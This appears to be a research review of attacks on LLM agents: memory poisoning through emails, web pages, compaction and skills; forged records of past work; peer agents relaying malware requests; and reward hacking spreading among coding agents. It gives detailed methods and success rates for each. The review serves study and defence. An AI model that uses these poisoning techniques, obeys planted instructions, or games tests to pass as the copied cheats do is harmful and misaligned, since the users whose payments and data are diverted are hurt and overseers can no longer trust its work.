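Ye and colleagues attacked only models from 2025. Besides OpenAI's models, they tested forged reasoning on GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, where it succeeded in 92%, 84% and 74% of attempts, respectively. They expect further training to teach models to recognize this particular trick, so the success rates against current models may well be much lower. They think the underlying confusion would remain, but checking this requires access to hidden states, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

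*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026) adapted the role probes to newer open Qwen and Gemma models and scored how strongly untrusted text registered as system text. When used to detect prompt injection, these scores had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model and the comparison. The scores are therefore still somewhat informative in 2026 models, though less reliable than the steep curves from gpt-oss-20b might suggest. The paper calls this test exploratory, and the untrusted text was in user messages, so the test does not establish what happens with tool results.

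Behaviour also varies greatly between models, as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mistral Nemo in Louck and colleagues' test showed. In some settings, some models can evidently overcome whatever makes them misjudge sources.

### From role probes to memory and peer messages

Ye and colleagues did not test persistent memory or messages between agents, so applying their account to either is an inference. The inference is most plausible for notes that a model writes in its own voice and later reads back through a tool, because they resemble the assistant answers that kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. But those answers were full replies in a conversation, and a note may be a single short line. Some memory systems also rewrite everything into separate facts or a graph, which may not sound like any particular speaker. None of the experiments connected a model's behaviour to the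 assistant score, so it is still unknown whether a model relies more on text with a high score.

A role identifies who wrote a text, so even a model that perceived roles perfectly could not use them to work out where the writer got the information. If the clerk agent rereads on Thursday a note it wrote on Monday, it is right to treat the words as its own, but it has no record that the account number came from an email. Role confusion can make an agent obey a forged note, but an agent can believe a false number in a genuine note without any role confusion.

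An agent could mistake a peer's message for its own or for the user's. If the clerk and payments agents run on the same model, they write alike, so the payments agent might mistake the clerk agent's message for its own. The test with the assistant answers used each model's own writing, so it doesn't show what happens when the peer is a different model, although the researchers noticed that several model families have similar styles of reasoning. If the clerk agent instead phrases its message as a request, as a person would, the payments agent might mistake it for the user's.

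The software can also cause this mistake by putting the wrong tag on a text, whatever the text's style. *When Context Gets Root* warns that models have learned to give text more influence once it carries a privileged tag. This seems to conflict with the finding that tags barely matter, but both can hold. Tags do shift where a model thinks neutral text comes from, and the probes work only because of this, but distinctive styles shift that judgment further. If a peer agent's request reads like a person's and arrives under a user tag, both the style and the tag would push the model to mistake it for a user's request.

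Position might matter for notes that the software inserts near the start of every session, since early text registered as system text in gpt-oss-20b. But the effect faded quickly with distance from the start, and a long system prompt usually comes before the notes. Agents can also rely too little on their own notes. Ye and colleagues suspect that coding agents abandon their plans partway through a task because the software stores the plans as tool text, which training has taught models to treat as disposable. They propose a separate role for plans but present the idea as speculation.

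An experiment on the accounts office could separate these explanations. The researchers would store the same false account number in two notes under the same tag, one written in the clerk agent's own style and one that reads like a line copied from an email. They would then record the role scores and the payments. If the agent paid the false account mainly after reading the note in its own style, that would be evidence of role confusion in memory. If it paid equally often after either note, the agent would be trusting anything in its context, and perceiving roles more accurately would not protect the supplier.

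## How outside text enters memory and changes later behaviour

An email that a clerk agent reads on Monday can change a payment it makes on Thursday only if the agent stores the new account number from the email, the software brings that note back into the context, and the model acts on it. Recent studies measure these steps separately, and the results differ a good deal from step to step. A model that is hard to fool with a document may still rely heavily on whatever it finds in its own memory.

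### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to persistent memory. The channels differ in what starts the write and in who or what decides the content.

The simplest way for outside text to enter memory is an explicit command to remember something, which the agent stores as told. Developers provide this channel for users, but a web page can contain the same kind of command. In one example, a page contains a request to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, and the agent stores this as the user's preference. The stored note omits the web page and attributes the preference to the user, who has real authority over the decision, so anyone who checks the note will probably accept it.

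An agent's system instructions may also tell it to save whatever seems relevant or important. The model then decides what qualifies and saves it without anyone asking it to. The clerk agent's note about the new account number could have entered memory this way. In a similar case from the paper, a network document states that re-entering one's password at a certain address is standard procedure, and the agent saves this as network policy. Such instructions rarely tell the model to consider where information came from, and a one-line note has no obvious place to record the source.

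The third channel is compaction, which some agents perform by writing a summary into persistent memory when the context fills up or the session ends. Dash and colleagues found that the prompts for these summaries typically do not require the model to separate trusted from untrusted text, so the origin of a claim is easily lost. The model also tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a false claim that appears in several places is more likely to end up in the summary.

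Finally, an agent that has completed a task can turn the experience into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. If a file led the agent to download settings from an attacker's server during the task, the download becomes a step in the skill, and the only visible reason for it is that the task succeeded. HERMES, one of the agents in the study, also revises its skills after use and treats steps that ran without an error as confirmed, so it can keep confirming the malicious download. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared delayed attacks through session context, memory and skills, and found skills the most vulnerable overall.

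### What two agents stored and later used

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. Each case hides one false or hostile text in something the agent handles during a task, such as a file, an email or a web page. A write counted as successful if the agent's memory afterwards contained the intended instruction or a paraphrase of it. They then opened a new session, asked about a related topic, and checked whether the agent's answer or actions reflected the stored text. They calculated how often this happened only for cases in which the write had succeeded. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, which both ran on gpt-oss-120b with their default settings.

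Writes succeeded in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. Given a successful write, the text influenced later behaviour in 17.40% and 64.70% of cases. The averages hide large differences between kinds of attack (all figures are percentages):

| What the text contained | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later influence | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
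| A command to remember something | Explicit command | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| A command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | Explicit command | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| The same claim several times | Compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
| A plausible false fact | Standing policy | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| A false record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
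| A hostile step in a task that becomes a skill | Experience to procedure | not supported | not supported | 58.33 | 61.67 |

The whole attack worked in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the products. Both systems used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it.

Dash and colleagues point to three design choices. HERMES has a more permissive policy than OpenClaw on what to save. It compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile text easily reaches. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned note is always in the context, where the operator's instructions normally appear. OpenClaw's notes enter the context only if the model calls a search tool. The benchmark changed all three at once, so it cannot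 show how much each contributes.

For the accounts office, the row on plausible false facts matters most. The whole attack worked in about 0.5% of those cases on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES. An office could greatly reduce its risk by choosing an agent that saves less and looks things up only when it needs them, though it would also lose some of the benefit of memory.

These figures come from one model, and they may be too low for some sources, because in the email, Slack and web cases the researchers labelled the hostile text as external data and told the agent not to trust it. Messages from an ordinary inbox may reach an agent without such a label.

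In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) measured much higher rates for poisoned emails. In one case, very similar to the false bank details, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, the agent stores the new address, and it later sends the user's message to the attacker. Across five agents and four models, about 98% of the attacks got into memory and about 60% took effect later. Agents of the kind they studied tend to save every interaction, while OpenClaw is selective, which probably explains much of the gap in storage rates. Their emails also included hidden instructions, so the results are not directly comparable.

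### Why injection detectors miss false facts

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection detectors as a defence against poisoned memories, which arrive through the same emails and web pages as injected commands. The best, PromptArmor, screens text with a 70-billion-parameter model. It flagged 67.67% of the poisoned texts and only 1% of the harmless ones. DataFilter did worse than chance, flagging 23% of the poisoned texts and 53.33% of the harmless ones.

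All four detectors did worst on texts without an obvious command, such as plausible false facts and false records of past success. PromptArmor caught 42.50% of these, and the others caught between 10.74% and 28.34%. Retraining PIGuard, a far smaller detector, on memory attacks raised its detection rate from 18.34% to 46.66%.

A false email about new bank details can read exactly like a genuine one, so a detector that relies on wording cannot determine whether the supplier really changed banks, however much it is trained.

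Detection works better when the attack has to include an instruction. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents to make assistants save false memories about their users. Simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states for as few as 125 documents could distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones with an AUC above 0.95.

### From storage to action in five memory systems

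MPBench compares two complete agents, while Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo tests five memory systems with a similar agent and follows them for longer. It has 155 trajectories, or sequences of sessions. In 93, the agent does one kind of work throughout (office tasks, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix all four kinds, and the last 31 repeat the mixed trajectories after a long history of ordinary conversations.

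In each run, the researchers planted one hostile instruction in a tool result, normally in the first session. The instruction called for something specific, such as sending $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. A later task counted as affected if the agent did it. With GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from OpenAI, the results for a single kind of work were as follows, again in percentages:

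| Memory system | Runs where the text was stored | Later tasks where it was retrieved | Acted on, given retrieval | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 | 89.84 | 23.39 | 21.02 | 44.01 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 | 33.43 | 23.21 | 7.76 | 9.31 |
| Letta | 98.92 | 64.88 | 23.59 | 15.30 | 46.26 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 | 56.70 | 13.93 | 7.90 | 21.02 |
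| Memora | 97.85 | 86.18 | 23.65 | 20.38 | 29.76 |

A-MEM retrieved the hostile text in 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent followed the text's instructions in 23.39% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives about 21%, which matches the 21.02% of all later tasks reported in the table. The storage rate is left out because the retrieval rate is already measured across all runs, including the few in which nothing was stored.

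How often a memory system stores outside text is a poor guide to how often that text affects later tasks. Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, yet the share of affected tasks ranged from under 8% to 21%. Graphiti keeps the full record of each session but answers searches with short facts about how things are related. In one inspected banking run, the record contained the entire instruction, but the search results left it out. Mem0 often loses the instruction when it extracts facts. Both systems protect the agent by accident. A false account number might survive this processing better than a command does, because it already has the form of a fact.

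Only 16.67% of Letta runs had any affected task, compared with 45.70% of A-MEM runs, though the shares of affected tasks were much closer. In the affected Letta runs, the agent seems to have followed the instruction repeatedly. Letta supplies a block of core memory in every session, so a poisoned entry there does not have to be retrieved by a search.

A hostile instruction stored in memory can also lead to new poisoned entries. If the agent follows the instruction, the memory system records that session too, and the new entry repeats the hostile content as something the agent has done before. In about 40% of the later tasks where A-MEM returned poisoned text, at least one of the returned entries had been created this way. Deleting the original note would not remove these entries, and they are harder to trace to the outsider because they come from the agent's own work.

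Tuning the instruction for each memory system helped mainly by making the stored text more persuasive, except with Mem0, where storage also improved substantially. With A-MEM, retrieval rose only from 89.84% to 93.37%, but the rate at which the agent acted on what it retrieved doubled to 47.13%. With Letta, that rate rose from 23.59% to 64.06%.

Tuning did not make the instructions more effective in the session where they arrived. With A-MEM, the agent immediately followed the untuned instructions in 25.27% of runs and the tuned ones in 19.35%, but tuning more than doubled the share of later tasks affected. In a security test that ended after the first session, the tuned instructions would have looked less dangerous.

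The choice of memory system also mattered with other models. When the agent and its memory ran on GPT-5.4-mini, the tuned text affected 0.28% of later tasks with Graphiti and 48.66% with Memora.

### Competition from older memories

Early attacks on agent memory succeeded partly because the memories were almost empty. AgentPoison (2024) also assumed that the attacker could write records directly into the memory store and that later requests would contain a trigger phrase. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers rarely have such access. Its attack, MINJA, requires only an ordinary user account on an agent that pools all its users' records.

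In MINJA, the attacker asks questions that lead the agent to store misleading worked examples, such as one that answers a question about patient A by looking up patient B's data. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these examples and imitates them. In tests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended example. The attack succeeded on 76.8% of test questions, meaning that the agent's answer to a later user contained the attacker's reasoning.

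The test memories started with at most four records, and the researchers added 30 to 50 harmless queries. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another. It barely changed in a shopping task.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack with more realistic memory contents in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). On GPT-4o-mini, it worked in 62% of attempts when the memory was empty, but in 6.67% when the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the same patient. The agent retrieved only three records per question, and the genuine ones usually matched the question better.

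Success rose again to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records at a time. By then the attacker had added four records to the original six, so the agent was retrieving nearly the whole store. Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison this way. That is plausible for crude attacks, but their test used a single pair of patients and compared records by spelling. A larger store does not help if the attacker's record is the most similar to the question.

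In MemoryDojo, hostile text was retrieved less often when it competed with ordinary conversations in memory. In the mixed sequences without earlier history, A-MEM retrieved the hostile text in 69.99% of later tasks and the agent acted on it in 11.78% of those, or 8.24% of all later tasks. When the memory held about 50 ordinary conversations before the work began, retrieval fell to 37.98%. The agent acted on the retrieved text at almost the same rate, 12.27%, so the share of affected tasks fell to 4.66%.

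The fall from 8.24% to 4.66% is therefore due to retrieval. A-MEM returns five entries, and the hostile one is less often among them when the store holds more harmless ones. When the hostile entry is retrieved, the agent is as likely to follow it as before.

The larger drop, from 21.02% to 8.24%, came with the switch to mixed work, where an instruction about bank transfers may appear during a travel booking. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the mixed runs used the tuned instructions, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

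A low share of affected tasks can also understate the risk. Even with the long history, 31.45% of A-MEM's runs included at least one affected task, and a single fraudulent transfer is enough to cause harm. The average also includes tasks unrelated to the attack. In the mixed sequences without history, the hostile text affected 22.34% of tasks in its own field and 3.54% of the others. The clerk agent's note matters when the agent is asked to pay that supplier, and few of the hundreds of unrelated notes in memory would match that request as well.

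### Resisting the document, trusting the memory

Pulipaka and colleagues call their attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory can lie unused through many conversations until a relevant one comes up. The false memory is usually a claim about the user, such as that they prefer a certain brand or want finished files uploaded to a certain address.

Models differed greatly in how often they stored false memories. When saving was left to the model, GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories intended to change its conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of these and 6.5% of those intended to change its actions as an agent. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when documents and memory tools followed Claude's or Gemini's format.

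To test the later steps fairly, the researchers placed false memories in every model's store, including models that had rarely saved any. A memory manager retrieved the false memory in 94% to 98% of agent tests when the next task was related to it, compared with 13% to 18% when the task was unrelated. When the false memory was in the context of a related task, Claude acted on it in 60% of tests and the other five models did so in 79% to 89%.

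Claude was thus much less cautious about its own memory than about documents. Measured end to end, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, mostly because the models differed in what they stored. A model like Claude is fairly safe as long as it controls what enters its memory. That protection largely disappears if another program, another user or a less careful model can write to the same store.

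### Forged records of past work

An agent may also keep records of its own decisions to avoid repeating work. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) forged such records in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*. In one set, they wrote that an earlier stage had already validated a batch of patient data. Further forgeries cited the first ones, so that skipping validation came to look like established practice. The agent received no instruction to skip validation, but it treated the step as complete and imported the data unchecked.

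This attack, FARMA, succeeded in up to 100% of trials against undefended agents. It requires an attacker who can already write to the memory store, perhaps through a compromised plugin, so the figure does not apply to someone who can only send an email. The attack also defeated a defence that compares memories and discards outliers, because the forged memories were repeated until they became the majority.

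Each forged entry had one label naming the agent as its source and another marking it as verified. The entries passed a check of these labels because whoever wrote an entry could also write its labels. A source field in a memory record is therefore only as reliable as the controls on who can write to it.

Karamchandani and colleagues proposed SENTINEL, a filter that looks for structural signs of forged reasoning. It reduced the attack success rate to as low as 0% and raised no false alarms on 326 genuine records. But according to *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), the filter's fixed checklist fails against an attacker who adapts to it. The later paper argues more generally that an attacker who controls an entry can satisfy any check based only on that entry. It proposes comparing claims of completed work with a log that only the software executing the actions can write to.

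Other checks on content have similar limits. Sunil and colleagues had a model score each candidate memory for trustworthiness before storage. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect scores, but 54 of them were poisoned. The attacks contained plausible justifications, and the score reflected how convincing an entry was.

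In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) used 1,227 cases to test checks applied when records are written to memory. Consistency checks, for example, stopped many attacks that relied on one bad record, but they were unreliable when several records became harmful only in combination, or when a record did harm only under certain later conditions. Checks at this stage cannot account for everything the software might later retrieve alongside a record.

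### Contamination without an attacker

Memory can mislead an agent even if everyone who writes to it is honest. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve several people from one shared memory. In its example, a user asks how many patients came in last year and explains that she means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. A colleague of hers later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a count for the past 12 months with no sign that the agent has applied her definition.

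The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks it might disturb. They used only tasks that GPT-4o completed correctly without the earlier exchange in memory. The shared store changed the outcome in 57.4% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace, and in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on two hospital databases. These results show how readily the agent applies one person's choice to everyone, but they don't measure how often an office's staff would get wrong answers, because the researchers chose pairs that were likely to clash.

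The stored information was all accurate, but it left out the scope of the first user's decision. She was entitled to decide what "last year" meant in her own question, but not in her colleague's. Storing her name would preserve that limit only if the software also had a rule that such definitions apply only to the person who gave them.

The researchers tried rewriting each exchange before storage to remove personal conventions. In Slack, where the store held only conversation, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. It fell from 60% to 41% on one hospital database and from 71% to 33% on the other. For these databases, the agent also stored code it had written, and the convention remained in the code after it was removed from the text. On one of the databases, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have no reason to question.

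Separate stores would prevent this kind of error, as well as leaks between users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which pooled retrieval disclosed one person's entries to another. Dividing the store by user blocked the disclosure, and so did checking who owned each entry, either during the search or before the results reached the model. However, these measures also stop colleagues from benefiting from each other's work, which is why organizations share a memory.

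### Attacks on deployed products

Security researchers have repeatedly demonstrated memory poisoning in commercial products. Karamchandani and colleagues cite SpAIware, in which injected instructions wrote entries to ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw. Dash and colleagues cite Johann Rehberger's February 2025 work on Google's Gemini and an October 2025 account by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, of web content corrupting an agent's long-term memory on Amazon Bedrock.

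Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The attacks were chosen from those that had already worked in the laboratory, so the counts confirm that real products are vulnerable but don't measure how often an arbitrary attack would succeed.

Evidence that people have used these attacks for gain is scarcer. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, which means planting recommendations in assistants' memories for profit. This fits the laboratory results, in which commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant and data theft among the harder ones. Users may also never notice a slightly biased product recommendation, whereas a supplier will eventually ask about a missing payment.

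The benchmarks do not measure how common such attacks are, because every test starts by giving the agent a poisoned text. The accounts office would have to estimate how many fraudulent emails reach its inbox. Businesses received emails with false bank details long before they had agents, but an agent with a memory could act on such an email either when it first reads it or when it recalls it later.

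## How far agents rely on messages from other agents

The payments agent sees only the clerk agent's message that the account is verified, not the supplier's email or the clerk agent's note. If it pays, this may be because the model is less careful with messages from other agents than with messages from strangers, or because it would have accepted the same message from anyone. Training models to be warier of other agents would help mainly in the first case.

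### Malware requests from users, documents and peers

The most widely cited evidence that models trust other agents too much is an experiment published in July 2025 and later revised. The researchers tried to make agents install malware by three routes. They put the harmful request directly into the agent's prompt, or hid it in a document that the agent retrieved. On the third route, one agent read the poisoned document and called a second agent, which had access to a terminal. A model counted as compromised if the malware ran and connected back to the attacker. Converted from percentages to numbers of models, the results were:

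| Route | First version, 17 models | Revised version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 7 (41.2%) | 17 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 9 (52.9%) | 15 (83.3%) |
| Request from a peer agent | 14 (82.4%) | 18 (100%) |

In the first version, peer requests look like a special weakness. Eight models refused the direct request but ran the malware for a peer, while only Gemini 2.5 Flash ran it on direct request and refused the peer. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus resisted both the direct request and the document but complied with the peer. The counts are slightly uncertain because one table lists Llama 3 8B as giving in to the direct request and another as resisting it.

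For the revised version, the researchers tried several combinations of message and command on each route. They evidently counted a model as compromised if any combination worked, since documents compromised 15 models in total, while the best single combination compromised only 14. With more attempts, the number of models compromised by the direct route rose from 7 to 17, which removed most of the contrast with the peer route. Only one model resisted every direct request but complied with a peer. The 100% result shows that agents will run malware for another agent, but direct requests succeeded so often that the peer's added effect can hardly be measured.

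Comparing the routes with the combination held fixed is more informative. One combination worked on all 18 models through a peer and had a success rate of 85.2% over the three routes together. If that is an average of 54 tests, one per model and route, then 46 succeeded, including 28 of the 36 (78%) through the other two routes. The success rate through a peer was therefore about 22 percentage points higher than through the other routes. The difference is probably a little smaller in general, because this combination had the highest success rate of any through a peer.

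Even that difference may have little to do with the sender being an agent. The second agent's system instructions said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so the developer had in effect made the calling agent its user. The command also arrived as a task from a caller instead of as hidden text in a document. To isolate the effect of the sender's identity, the researchers would have had to send one agent the same request under the same instructions and change only the sender's name.

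The danger is real under either explanation, because the second agent could not see the poisoned document that the first had relied on. But 17 of the 18 models also ran malware when no other agent was involved, so a developer who read only the headline figures might wrongly conclude that models need special training against other agents.

### Messages changed in transit

An attacker can misuse an agent's name without controlling the agent. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) cites Agent-in-the-Middle, a 2025 attack that intercepts messages between agents. Intercepting even one channel was enough to steer a group's decisions or degrade its reasoning.

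This attack uses an agent's genuine reputation to pass off false content. If someone changed the account number in the clerk agent's message on its way to the payments agent, the payments agent could be right to trust the clerk agent and still pay the wrong account. A check that the text is unaltered would stop this attack but not the one in the malware experiment, where the calling agent really did send the request.

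### Setting the level of trust

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) experimentally varied the trust between agents, without including an attacker. One agent, the custodian, holds sensitive information, and another, the seeker, needs some of it for a legitimate task. For example, a project manager's agent asks for personnel costs to plan the next quarter's budget. The total payroll is enough, so a reply that also lists names and salaries discloses too much.

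The researchers gave the custodian a trust score towards the seeker, τ, of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They ran 1,488 conversations based on 19 scenarios, some in companies and others on deep-sea expeditions or a Mars colony. Their main measure is the over-exposure rate:

OER(S, τ) = conversations that disclosed more than the task needed ÷ all conversations in scenario S at trust level τ.

With AgentScope, one of three software frameworks they used to connect the agents, the average rates were as follows:

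| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The rise is large, but the researchers partly built it into the design. The trust score also controlled how strictly the custodian checked a disclosure, how readily it refused and whether it added details about individuals. A custodian with a score of 0.9 therefore had looser rules as well as a more trusted colleague. The experiment shows that models disclose more when developers configure them to trust, but it does not measure how much they trust a peer without being told to.

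Xu and colleagues call the result a paradox because trust is supposed to make agents more successful as well as less safe. Their evidence that it makes agents more successful is weak. The task success rates they give for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its over-exposure rates, so the two measures aren't separate.

The choice of framework affected disclosure about as much as trust did. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 12% of conversations on AgentScope, 26% on LangGraph and 38% on AutoGen. That 26-point range is as large as the average effect on DeepSeek of raising trust from 0.1 to 0.9. The rate also varied with the type of request. It averaged 41% for emergencies and requests outside the seeker's normal task, but 20% when the seeker impersonated someone, probably because an open impersonation is easier to spot.

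Xu and colleagues tested two defences separately. One divided the sensitive information among several custodians so that none could disclose it all, and the other added a guardian agent to check replies before they were sent. At high trust, dividing the information reduced Llama-3-8B's over-exposure rate from 71% to 38%, and adding the guardian reduced it to 36%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 50% to 39% with divided information and to 40% with the guardian. At low trust, dividing the information raised the rate from 5% to 15% for Llama-3-8B and from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek. The researchers attribute this increase to the extra messages between custodians, which count as slight exposure under their strict measure.

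### How one agent can move a group

In a larger group, an agent hears from several peers, and they hear from one another. Abedini and colleagues describe this with a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to explain how people revise their opinions in a group. Let bᵢ(t) be agent i's belief in round t, for instance the probability it gives to an answer. In the next round its belief is

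bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t).

The first term pulls the agent back to sᵢ, its opinion before any discussion, and γᵢ measures its attachment to that opinion. The second term keeps part of its current belief, in proportion to αᵢ. The third adds its peers' beliefs, where wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j. An agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose three agents must judge whether a supplier's new account is genuine. An attacker controls one of them, which always reports a probability of 1. The two honest agents start at 0, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and each gives half its peer weight to the attacker's agent and half to the other honest agent. The honest agents' beliefs stay equal to each other, so both follow

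b(t+1) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × b(t) + 0.8 × 0.5 × [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × b(t)] = 0.2 + 0.6b(t).

The honest agents' belief rises from 0 to 0.20, 0.32 and 0.39 in the first three rounds and settles at 0.50. If each had kept hearing only the other's original opinion, they would have settled at 0.33. The further rise to 0.50 occurs because each treats the other's shift as independent evidence, even though the attacker caused both shifts.

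With no attachment to their first opinion (γ = 0), the honest agents would follow b(t+1) = 0.25 + 0.75b(t) and end up at 1, in full agreement with the attacker. In a group of any size, if one agent never changes its opinion and the others have no attachment to their first opinions, it eventually brings everyone connected to it to its opinion, even if they give it little weight.

Where the honest agents settle also depends on the position of the attacker's agent in the network. In the example, if the attacker's agent is at the centre of a star, where the others receive messages only from the centre, the honest agents settle at 0.67. If an honest agent is at the centre and the attacker's agent is on the edge, the central agent settles at 0.43 and the other honest agent at 0.29.

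Abedini and colleagues compared the model with real discussions among four to eight agents, using six language models. The agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on which software tool fits a request. The attacker's agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer for ten rounds. An attack succeeded against an honest agent if that agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. This measure covered only questions that every honest agent answered correctly when no attacker was present.

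The order of the results matched the theory. In groups of six, attacks succeeded 65% of the time from the centre of a star network, 33% when every agent heard all the others, and 24% from the edge of a star. A supervisor that assigns tasks to workers is at the centre of a star, so this common layout gives a compromised supervisor the most influence. Adding honest agents generally reduced the attacker's success but could not cancel the advantage of the central position.

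The equation also fitted the recorded beliefs closely, explaining 85% to 98% of their variance, depending on the model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it to rounds 0 to 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, it explained 77% to 97%. This test is easier than it sounds, because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so predicting no further change might also do well. The equation also predicted which layouts would be most vulnerable, which is stronger evidence for it.

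In principle, the equation separates a peer's identity, represented by wᵢⱼ, from its opinion, bⱼ, but the fitted weight also reflects how well the peer argues. The researchers used instructions to make some agents more persuasive, which increased those agents' influence without changing their names or answers. A large fitted weight therefore doesn't show whether a model is responding to the peer's identity or to its arguments.

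One of their defences manipulates identity more directly, by putting a trust score next to each sender's name and instructing the agents to rank their peers by it. In one version, agents earned their scores by answering ten warm-up questions. This reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5 mini from 19% to 2%. But when the attacker's agent answered the warm-up questions correctly and then began to lie, the rate rose to 83% on GPT-5 mini and 95% on GPT-OSS-120B, where it had been 9% without scores. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions lowered these rates to 35% and 15% respectively, still above the rates with no defence.

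Identity can therefore have a very strong effect when the software instructs a model to rely on it. The scores accurately recorded the warm-up but were poor evidence of what the agent would say next. In the accounts office, a clerk agent that has reported a hundred invoices correctly might earn a high score, but the payments agent couldn't use that score to determine whether anyone phoned the supplier this time.

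### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent's peers can also influence it to misbehave without an outside attacker and without asking it to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded to get a passing score. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

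Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' code submissions from the previous round, each labelled accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 94% among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% among those who saw only honest work.

These two groups depended on what live teammates had happened to submit, so part of the gap may come from some problems being easier to cheat on. Vaid found a smaller but still very large effect in a more controlled experiment, which planted the records and varied only the number of accepted cheats. When the record contained no accepted cheat, 44% of GPT-5.6-Luna agents cheated, as did 9% of those running on GPT-4.1 and 17% of those on GPT-5.6-Terra. A single accepted cheat raised these shares to 96%, 86% and 58% respectively.

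The agents imitated the cheating without being told to. The file contained code and a verdict but no request to copy either, so a filter that looks for instructions in messages from peers would find nothing to remove. In a separate test, the cheating agent also recommended its method in the team chat, but this made no difference. With the recommendation, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it.

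The code a peer shared affected agents more than who the peer was. When Vaid showed lone agents an unattributed working cheat, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Attributing the same code to a teammate whose work had been accepted did not raise the number further. In another comparison, all 84 agents copied a cheat shown as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the identical code shown as their own earlier attempt, so they relied heavily on both but somewhat more on the peer. Whether an agent had actually written the code had a larger effect. Of 84 agents, 48 copied cheats that agents had written, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats that the experimenters had written.

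The agents seem to have inferred from the record that the system permits cheating. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents also cheated without a teammate. When lone agents read that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. The automated check had authority only to grade the code, but many agents treated its grade as if it also cancelled the rule against cheating.

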